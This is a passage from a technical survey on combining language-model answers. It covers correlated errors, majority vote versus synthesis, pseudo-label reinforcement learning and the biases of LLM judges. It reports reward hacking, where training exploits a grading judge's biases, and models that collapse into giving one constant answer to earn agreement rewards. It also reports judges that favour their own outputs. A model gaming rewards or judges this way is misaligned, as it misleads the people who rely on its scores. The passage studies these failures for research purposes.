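Repeated samples from one model can agree even more. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, pooled runs by 53 people on a graduate course, who sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its answers agreed less often. Telling GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate of its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. These models are well behind current ones, so the rates are out of date, but a synthesiser still can't determine whether 40 matching answers are right by counting them.

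### Whether stronger models share more errors

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for 130 models. Their score compares how often two models agree, $c_{obs}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{exp}$:

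$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}.$$

If two models agree on 70% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.4. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the score rose with accuracy. The score was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better, then correlated their errors. They also estimated how many independent judges a group is worth. For n judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, this is

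$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
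| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

By this measure, three frontier judges from three companies provide less independent information than two unrelated judges would. Choosing a different provider barely helped, since frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models.

But faulty labels could account for much of the high correlation. The three frontier judges are wrong on only 8% of pairs. If 5% of the labels were mistaken and all three judges contradicted them, the judges' measured errors would have a correlation of 0.6 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and found little change, but they tested a group of weaker judges, which make many more errors. Goel and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because one of their two tests was MMLU-Pro,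 where Bradley found the faulty questions.

A higher correlation also doesn't mean that stronger models fail together more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Based on the averages in the table, two of the best frontier judges are both wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with about 16% for two of the open models. Stronger candidates therefore produce fewer sets in which every answer is wrong, but when such a set occurs, they are more likely to repeat one another's errors.

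Errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

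### When every candidate is wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) counted the questions that every model in a group got wrong. The groups had 67 models for mathematics, 18 for programming and 52 for the multiple-choice version of GPQA.

| Test | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Hard programming-contest problems | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
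| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond, with the options removed | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

Lucky guesses can hide many shared failures, as the two GPQA rows show. When the models had to write their own answers, about one question in eight got no correct answer from any of them.

The mathematics figure may be too high, because Chen's program matched answers automatically and may have marked some correct answers wrong. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on MATH-500, which is surprisingly low for a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

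A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a mathematics figure of 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. Its predictions were accurate for groups of two but became worse as the group grew, as expected under the common-shock model.

Chen's counts don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer. If they did, a synthesiser would have no differing answers to combine. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features. On 172 of the 3,000 items, all four gave the same wrong answer, so only a synthesiser that overruled all of them could have been right.

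Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. If 15 models had independent biases, averaging their answers would make the bias almost four times smaller. On three of the four sets of questions, averaging made almost no difference. Similar training text could cause this, but so could the way the questions were written or errors in the answer key.

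### When the right answer is in the minority

In *RE-PRESENT*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of five open models on seven multiple-choice tests. They called a question disputed if at most three of the five models agreed. On disputed questions, majority vote scored 49% with the smaller models and 51% with the larger ones, while the oracle scored 90% and 92%.

The gap of about 40 points overstates how often a good solution was outvoted, because if five models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 78% of the disputed questions. The right answer was still often among the candidates, but improving selection proved difficult. With the smaller models, a selector trained on the models' confidence and level of agreement scored 54.7%, while simply multiplying the probabilities they gave each option scored 54.9%.

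Xiong and colleagues got more from asking the models each disputed question again, both with only the two leading options and with all the options in reverse order. With the smaller models, answers that stayed the same were right a little over half the time, and answers that changed were right about a quarter of the time. Adding this evidence raised accuracy across all questions by 1.2 points for the smaller models and 0.8 for the larger ones.

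In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine the reasoning instead of the answers. Their agents are copies of a small language model that discuss a problem. Yang and colleagues call it "confabulation consensus" when several agents settle on the same unsupported argument, and they attribute it to shared training data, shared habits from later training and prompts that steer every agent the same way. Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because their votes aren't independent evidence.

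Their system, AgentAuditor, looks for the points where the agents' arguments part:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It builds a tree from the steps. Steps with similar meanings share a node, and a step that differs starts a new branch.
3. At each fork, it collects the steps that the branches have in common and the next few steps of each branch.
4. A language model, the auditor, compares the branches for factual errors, faulty logic, broken constraints and unjustified assumptions, then picks one.
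5. The system follows that branch to the next fork and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer. It can also keep several branches open and decide between them at the end.

Ten agents that make the same argument form one branch of the tree, so repetition doesn't count as extra evidence. The auditor still receives the number of agents supporting each branch, so Yang, Li and colleagues also train it not to favour a branch just because most agents support it. The training examples pair a branch that leads to the right answer with one that leads to a wrong answer, and are balanced so that a branch's popularity doesn't indicate whether it is right.

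The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. The judge picks an answer after reading all the reasoning. The solver seems to receive the same material but works out a new solution, so it is the closest of these methods to synthesis.

| Method | Majority is right | Only a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| LLM judge | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Solver | 76.9% | 34.7% |
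| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The judge nearly always failed when the majority was wrong. The solver was more independent of the majority, but it also got wrong almost a quarter of the questions that a vote would have got right. It would beat voting only if there were more than about 67 questions with a correct minority for every 100 with a correct majority. For AgentAuditor, the threshold is only about four. Across four tests and four ways of organising the discussion, AgentAuditor beat voting by an average of 3.2 points.

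On AMC, a harder competition, AgentAuditor scored 81.8% when only a minority of agents was right, and the judge scored 72.7%. Those percentages match nine and eight correct answers out of 11, so the difference could be a single problem. Training on similar problems may also explain some of AgentAuditor's advantage on both tests, and such training would help any judge. The paper acknowledges that AgentAuditor can do little when every agent makes the same mistake, because it selects a branch.

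### One bad candidate among good ones

Majority vote can handle a single bad candidate because several correct answers outnumber one wrong one. Synthesis usually can too. Zhang and colleagues' trained synthesiser did as well as voting when most candidates were correct. Untrained synthesisers seem less reliable. Farmanfarmaian's synthesiser scored below voting even when two or more candidates were correct, and the solver in the AgentAuditor study lost far more accuracy.

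None of these studies measured the harm directly by replacing one good candidate with a bad one and leaving everything else unchanged. The GSM8K results include questions on which all the agents were right, so they probably understate the effect of a dissenting wrong answer. Long reports may be more vulnerable than short answers, because a synthesiser can carry over a false claim that appears only in the bad report, while a selector that picks a good report leaves out everything in the bad one.

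### Mixing models or resampling one

Mixing models should make their errors less alike, but it can also bring in worse answers. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote with ties broken at random is right 83.5% of the time, 6.5 points less than the best model alone.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that equal votes are the best rule for independent models of equal accuracy. If accuracies differ, a model that is right with probability x on questions with K options should get a weight of

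$$\log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}.$$

In the example, the strong model gets a weight of 3.3 and each weaker one gets 1.5, so the two weaker models together can't outvote the strong one, though three could. The rule requires accuracy estimates, and plain weights like these still give too much influence to models that share errors.

Synthesis faces the same trade-off between the variety of the candidates and their quality. The original Mixture-of-Agents system of Wang and colleagues combined several open models and scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questioned whether the models needed to be different and proposed Self-MoA, which synthesises an answer from several samples of one strong model. These samples share more errors than answers from different models do, but none of them comes from a weaker model. Self-MoA beat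 mixtures of different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the mixed models varied in quality.

Chen's results show both sides of this trade-off. Across the 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. Chen then compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three from the best of those models. The different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, and their errors were less correlated (0.42 versus 0.80). On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be chance.

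Choosing models from different families is a crude way to get varied errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs within a family. But both members of a pair accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9% of the time) as within them (9.8%). With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly more often than pairs within a family.

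Improving models' accuracy can reduce shared errors more than making the models more varied, because the rate of shared errors depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers that rate to 8.2%, while cutting each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%.

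*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a more precise way to choose. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well the text of each pair of models compressed together, after allowing for length and character frequency. Text with shared patterns compresses better. Pairs whose text had less in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers controlled for this measure.

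Under majority vote, groups of five chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones than other equally capable groups. The vote gave no answer unless at least three matched, so some of the avoided errors probably became unanswered questions. That is useful where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. A synthesiser would at least receive the conflicting answers, but Tieman and Markou tested only voting.

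## Training experiments that use synthesised answers as labels

Synthesis takes several model calls for every question. Developers could avoid these repeated calls by training a model to give the better answer in one attempt. Reinforcement learning normally needs an answer key or a test suite for this, as AggLM's training did, and most open-ended tasks have neither. If a synthesised answer is usually better than a single attempt, it can serve as a pseudo-reference, which a program uses in place of the ground truth to grade the model's attempts. But training then rewards any mistake the pseudo-reference contains.

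### Rewards without an answer key

*Compute as Teacher*, first posted in September 2025 and revised in May 2026, tests this on three small models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight attempts.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads all eight and writes a pseudo-reference.
3. Each attempt earns a reward for agreeing with the pseudo-reference.
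4. Reinforcement learning then favours the better-rewarded attempts.

The synthesiser is a frozen copy, so it stays the same while the model changes. Its prompt leaves out the question. In an early test on competition mathematics, including the question raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, and the researchers thought omitting it would help stop the synthesiser from simply solving the problem again.

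In mathematics, an attempt $o$ earns a reward by matching the final answer of the pseudo-reference $s$:

$$R(o;s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o \text{ and } s \text{ have the same final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Good health advice can take many forms, so matching doesn't work there. Instead, the frozen copy turns the pseudo-reference into at least five yes-or-no criteria, called a self-proposed rubric. GPT-4o judges each attempt against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the n criteria that the attempt meets:

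$$R(o)=\frac{\text{number of criteria that } o \text{ meets}}{n}.$$

If a user asks about mild high blood pressure, the criteria might require the response to acknowledge the symptoms, suggest changes in diet and exercise, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definitive diagnosis and use an empathetic tone. An attempt that gives a definitive diagnosis but meets the other four criteria earns 0.8.

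The training algorithm, GRPO, computes a weight for each of the eight attempts by subtracting the average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If four attempts earn 0.8 and four earn 0.4, the first four get a weight of +1 and the others −1. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

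This limits what synthesis can add in mathematics. When the synthesised answer matches none of the eight attempts, they all earn zero, so a correct answer recovered from an all-wrong set provides no training signal. A pseudo-reference can provide a signal only when it matches an answer that some attempt already gave, and a good selector could also have picked that answer. An answer key, the training counterpart of oracle selection, would always reward the correct attempts. Rubrics are less restrictive because an attempt can earn partial credit for partly matching a synthesised report that no single attempt equalled.

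### Synthesised and selected labels in mathematics

Before any training, the researchers compared synthesis with selection. On MATH-500, Qwen's synthesised answer differed from the majority vote on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86% of those cases. For Gemma, the figures were 7.4% and 82%. Qwen's synthesised answer differed from the model's own choice of its best attempt on 6.5% of questions and was right in 82% of those cases. For Gemma, the figures were 9.9% and 70%.

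These rates imply that synthesis should beat majority vote by at least 3.5 points for Qwen and 4.7 points for Gemma. Qwen's reported accuracy is consistent with this, at 86% for synthesis and 81% for majority vote. Gemma's reported gap is only about one point, with 75% for synthesis and 74% for majority vote. Differences between runs may explain some of this discrepancy, but the advantage of synthesis for Gemma is uncertain. For Llama, both methods scored 53%.

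Synthesis also produced correct answers for about 1% of questions from all-wrong sets, the figure used in the theory section. To check that it wasn't just benefiting from an extra model call, the researchers gave Qwen's synthesiser one attempt instead of eight. Accuracy was 79% for a single attempt, 80% for synthesis from one attempt and 85% for synthesis from eight. The other seven attempts clearly helped overall. But this test doesn't show how well an extra call would do at solving the question afresh, because the synthesiser still read an attempt and never saw the question by itself. The average also mostly reflects questions on which some attempt was right, so it is weak evidence about the all-wrong sets.

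A rough calculation shows how often a fresh attempt could succeed on those sets after eight failures. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts fail and a ninth succeeds is $p(1-p)^8$. For a model that averages 79%, this can happen on at most about 1% of all questions, and would happen on about 0.4% if most questions were either easy or nearly impossible for the model. The reported 1% exceeds that lower estimate by about three questions in 500, so the wrong attempts may have helped. However, answers in an unexpected format could also account for that many, as they did for most of the apparent recoveries that Qi and colleagues checked.

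The paper prints one recovery, on a problem whose correct answer was $1+274i$. All eight of Gemma's attempts contained calculation errors, and two of them got the same division wrong, which the synthesiser did correctly. The researchers doubt that the model could easily have found the method without the attempts, but a fresh attempt might also have avoided the arithmetic errors.

After training, Llama scored 56% with synthesised labels, 53% with majority-vote labels and 51% with labels from the attempt to which the model assigned the highest probability. The lead over majority vote is 15 questions out of 500, each score has a standard error of two points, and the comparison covers only one model. The model was also trained and tested on the same 500 questions, though training didn't use the correct answers. This setup is reasonable for someone who needs answers to a fixed set of questions,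 but it doesn't show that the model would do better on new ones.

### Results on health advice

The HealthBench experiment did test on new questions. The researchers held out 500 of the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations and graded the responses with criteria written by physicians. The table shows scores for both benchmarks. The paper reports two slightly different scores for synthesis, so the table gives both.

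| Model | Test | One answer before training | Synthesis from eight attempts | One answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | HealthBench | 35% | 39%, 42% | 43% |
| Qwen 3 4B | HealthBench | 39% | 42%, 44% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench | 29% | 32%, 35% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MATH-500 | 70% | 74%, 75% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 4B | MATH-500 | 78% | 81%, 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 42% | 52%, 53% | 56% |

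On HealthBench, one answer from a trained model was about as good as a synthesis of eight attempts from the untrained model, at roughly a ninth of the cost per question. It is less clear whether training surpassed synthesis, because Qwen's score after training lies between its two synthesis scores.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison with selection. The best selector scored 37% for Gemma, 40% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Synthesis led by three to five percentage points if we use its higher scores, but if we use its lower scores, it led by two points for Gemma and Qwen and tied for Llama. The paper gives no oracle score, so we can't tell whether synthesis beat picking the best of the eight attempts.

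Self-proposed rubrics did about as well in training as the physicians' own criteria. Gemma scored 43% with self-proposed rubrics and 39% with physicians' criteria, Qwen scored 43% with both, and Llama scored 38% and 40% respectively. Gemma's result is odd because the test used physicians' criteria, which should have favoured training on them. The error bars cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so repeating the training could reverse this result. In the HealthBench experiments in *Health-SCORE* (2026), however, automatically generated rubrics gave worse results than criteria chosen to suit each question, which did nearly as well as the benchmark's own.

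Much of the benefit came from having a rubric at all. Llama rose from 29% to 34% with rubrics written from the question alone, and to 38% with rubrics written from the synthesised answer. Training against a selected attempt, the most probable one under the model, gave 33%. Selecting by probability is a weak method, and the researchers did not report training against the model's own choice of best attempt, which had scored higher before training.

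Llama's score also depended on how the pseudo-reference was used in training. When GPT-4o judged only whether an attempt was equivalent to the pseudo-reference, Llama fell to 18%, well below its starting point. When Llama learned to imitate the synthesised answers, much as Khairi and colleagues' student models did, it scored 28%, which was still lower than when the answers were used to write criteria.

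### The same judge in training and testing

GPT-4o determined the rewards during the HealthBench training and also graded the final test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise the score by improving the response or by catering to the biases, and both look like progress if the same judge grades the test.

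This favours the trained models over untrained synthesis, because only the trained models could learn GPT-4o's preferences. It matters less for the comparison between synthesis and selection before training. The researchers penalised responses longer than 750 tokens, which guards against the common bias towards long answers. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also used one model, GPT-4.1, for both roles on the same benchmark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took a stricter approach, comparing the training judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models from different companies.

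The choice of judge can change the scores greatly. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with a larger Llama model as the judge and graded by another large Llama model. It scored 54%, compared with 38% in the main experiment. *MeditronFO* (2026) notes that the scores are also not directly comparable with published HealthBench results, because the benchmark's original grader is GPT-4.1.

### Training on the majority's answer

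A simpler method uses the majority vote as the label. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) call this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for the rest.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result was close to the same model's score when trained on the answer key. As in *Compute as Teacher*'s mathematics experiment, the model was trained on the same questions it was tested on. On GPQA, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

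The trained model's single answers on MATH-500 were also far more accurate than the initial model's majority votes, which were right 66.4% of the time. A model can therefore surpass its first pseudo-references without synthesis, because its votes improve as it does and what it learns from one question can help with another.

Training can work even when most of the labels are wrong, because a wrong attempt still correctly gets no reward if it differs from the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 12 and eight attempts give 15, 15, 12, 9, 7, 4, 20 and 31. The majority answer is 15, so that becomes the label. The two 15s wrongly get a reward and the 12 wrongly gets none, but the other five attempts are wrong and correctly get none,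 so five of the eight rewards are correct.

A shared error removes this protection. If six attempts give 15, one gives 12 and one gives 9, only the reward for the 9 is correct. Reward accuracy is also a flattering measure in the first case, since the only answers that training encourages are the two wrong ones. GRPO even gives them extra weight, because there are few of them. When a share f of the attempts earns the reward, each of those attempts gets a weight of

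$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}},$$

which is 1.73 for two attempts out of eight and 0.58 for six out of eight. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds positive rewards unless one answer has a clear lead. That helps when wrong answers are scattered, but a shared error often has a clear lead.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the majority vote's error into chance variation between samples and a bias that remains because the model's most common answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the chance variation, and the bias is generally impossible to detect without outside information.

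### How a shared error becomes a rewarded error

Each round of training makes the majority answer more common, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this mathematically. If the majority answer has probability p, a full update with this reward changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,w}{p\,w + (1-p)},$$

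where w is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move from its previous version.

If w = 2 and the model starts with a shared wrong answer at 60% and the right answer at 30%, the odds of the wrong answer double in each round, from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12. After three rounds, the wrong answer's probability is 92% and the right answer's has fallen to about 6%. Real training steps are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same, the model eventually gives it every time. This also applies when the first majority answer is right, which is why the method often works.

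They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only increased its confidence in that answer.

A synthesiser could interrupt this process by choosing a correct minority answer, as it did on some of the questions where it disagreed with the vote. This is less likely when nearly all the attempts share the mistake. Freezing the synthesiser doesn't remove the danger, because its input still comes from the latest attempts of the model being trained. Its prompt also leaves out the question, which makes it harder to detect when all the attempts are wrong.

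*Compute as Teacher* reports that progress eventually stopped. Synthesising an answer from a trained model's attempts gave a result barely better than a single attempt, because the attempts had become so similar that the synthesiser had few differences to resolve. Once all eight attempts agree on a mathematical answer, they earn the same reward and training on that question stops, whether the answer is right or wrong. With rubrics, small differences in reward may persist, but GRPO magnifies them, including any caused by the judge's inconsistency, when it divides by the standard deviation.

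### From shared errors to collapse

Majority-vote training can destroy a model's ability to answer, not just stop improving it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7B model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on other problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while its reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. Since all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward.

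*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a model that came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer was 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model whose training had rewarded only agreement. The model could still solve a problem, correctly working out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but it then gave 0 as its final answer.

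He et al. found that in runs of 600 steps each, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the majority answer was wrong for almost all 32.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some changes to a model, such as a general preference for a particular number, affect its answers to every problem. Every problem can strengthen that preference, whereas with N problems, the model settles on an answer to each one at only 1/N of the speed. More problems therefore give the shared preference more time to take over. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

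$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In a small neural network, removing the shared preference prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs were right no more often than a forecast of collapse every time.

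Errors that differ from problem to problem do much less harm than errors that are consistent across problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the direction in which different rewards push a model with the direction produced by an answer key's rewards. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Majority-vote rewards scored 0.997. Reversing 20% of the answer key's rewards at random left the score at about 1, because the errors cancelled out across problems. Reversing the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. A reward model, whose preferences apply to every problem, scored slightly but measurably below 1. An LLM judge with a consistent bias could have the same effect, which is another reason to check the HealthBench results with a different judge.

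Wilson and colleagues followed training for only about 20 steps, far fewer than Shafayat and colleagues' model took to collapse. Even in that short run, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the answer key as labels, but only to 77.2% with the model's own votes.

*Compute as Teacher* reports no collapse in up to 1,000 steps. Its 500 mathematics problems are close to the number at which He and colleagues' model collapsed, but its models had already learned to follow instructions, which tends to delay collapse. Separating the effect of synthesis from that of the starting model would require two long runs from the same starting model, one with synthesised labels and one with majority-vote labels.

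Several remedies use evidence from outside the vote. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled questions to detect when performance peaks, and stopping training there. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) corrects a limited number of pseudo-labels, choosing the wrong ones that distort training most. This gave the largest gains, while training still collapsed with other ways of choosing which labels to correct. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the answer with the most votes is rewarded only if a formal proof confirms it. One model averaged 35.4% across mathematics, code and general tests with this method, compared with 32.6% with majority-vote training and 24.0% before either.

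## How to validate scores when no verifier exists

On tasks without an answer key, such as research reports, a claim that synthesis beat selection rests on an LLM judge, a rubric that a judge applies, or agreement between models. Each can favour synthesised text for reasons unrelated to its quality. For example, if a judge overrates synthesis by four points and scores it three points ahead, synthesis is actually one point behind.

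### Biases that can favour synthesised text

A merged answer can easily be longer than any of its sources, and LLM judges react strongly to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how verbose responses were correlated at 0.87 with actual length, while human ratings of the same responses correlated at only 0.44. These ratings were of verbosity, not quality, but a judge that tracks length so closely may also reward it. Using several judges or reversing the order of the answers does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

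*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three judges preferred longer responses but a fourth did not, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. To separate style from substance, researchers could have the synthesiser rewrite the selected answer without seeing the other candidates, and instruct it to add no new content. If the synthesised answer no longer scores higher than this rewrite, its earlier lead probably came from the writing.

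Judges may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. Comparing raw scores would have missed this bias in one model, Terra, which gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

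Some of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is ordinary error on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. Studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that the bias can also extend to related models, so the judge should ideally come from a developer whose models wrote neither the candidates nor the synthesised answer.

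The judge should not know which method produced an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story constraints, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the models did not know who had chosen each set. Adding labels made the models raise their scores for sets labelled as their own and lower them for sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had chosen them. Hiding the labels may reduce bias less in ordinary prose, because a judge might recognise the style.

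The most serious bias arises when researchers score answers against a synthesised reference. Suppose synthesis is right on 80 of 100 questions and selection on 84. If the synthesised answers serve as the reference, synthesis scores 100%. Selection might match the reference on 76 questions where both are right and four where both make the same mistake, so it would score 80% and appear 20 points worse despite being the better method. A second synthesis of the same candidates would give a less blatantly biased reference, but it would still repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

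### Running the whole procedure on hidden answers

The main check is to run the whole process, from sampling candidates to judging results, on tasks whose answers the researchers know but hide from the models and the judge. The researchers can then measure synthesis's lead over picking the best candidate twice, once with the judge's scores and once with the known answers. If the two leads differ, the lead based on the judge's scores for tasks without known answers is suspect too.

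Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, used this approach for 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They wanted an automatic check that could reject wrong answers before people spent time on them. They chose one by testing several on answers to 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key they hid from the checking models. Their percentages imply that 65 of the 500 answers were correct.

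| Check | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 6 |
| o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, several stages, both must accept | 40 | 16 | 49 |

The simplest check would have put the answers' accuracy at 89% when it was 13%. The strictest check did much better, but most of the answers it accepted were still wrong. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every answer (87%). A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its quality when most answers are wrong. The true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) are more informative. For the strictest check, they were 25% and 5.5%.

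A weak judge may rank methods in the wrong order. Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six checks of different strength. Four of the five came first under at least one check, and only the strongest check gave the true order. The simple checks also overrated answers from the judge's own model or another model in the same family. A multi-stage check with o3 largely removed that bias, but it took many more model calls.

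Good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Nie and colleagues ran the same checks on 30 Stack Exchange questions with accepted answers and found a similar pattern of accuracy. They then applied a multi-stage check to the unanswered questions. Human reviewers could assess 91 of the 144 answers that passed, and found ten correct (11%). On Humanity's Last Exam, 31% to 40% of the answers that passed comparable checks were correct.

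The check may not have got worse, since the same true-positive and false-positive rates would produce this drop if only 3% or 4% of the models' answers to the unsolved questions were right. But the reviewers also found many answers that cited non-existent references, which the check had missed. Testing the check on short exam answers would reveal little about that problem or about bias towards long reports.

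The proxy tasks should also include enough close calls. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were about 96% accurate overall but only 62% to 66% on ambiguous items. Synthesis and selection often return the same answer on easy questions, so the comparison depends mostly on the ambiguous ones, where judges are least reliable.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

When researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its scores. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so the observed rate is

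$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta)f.$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

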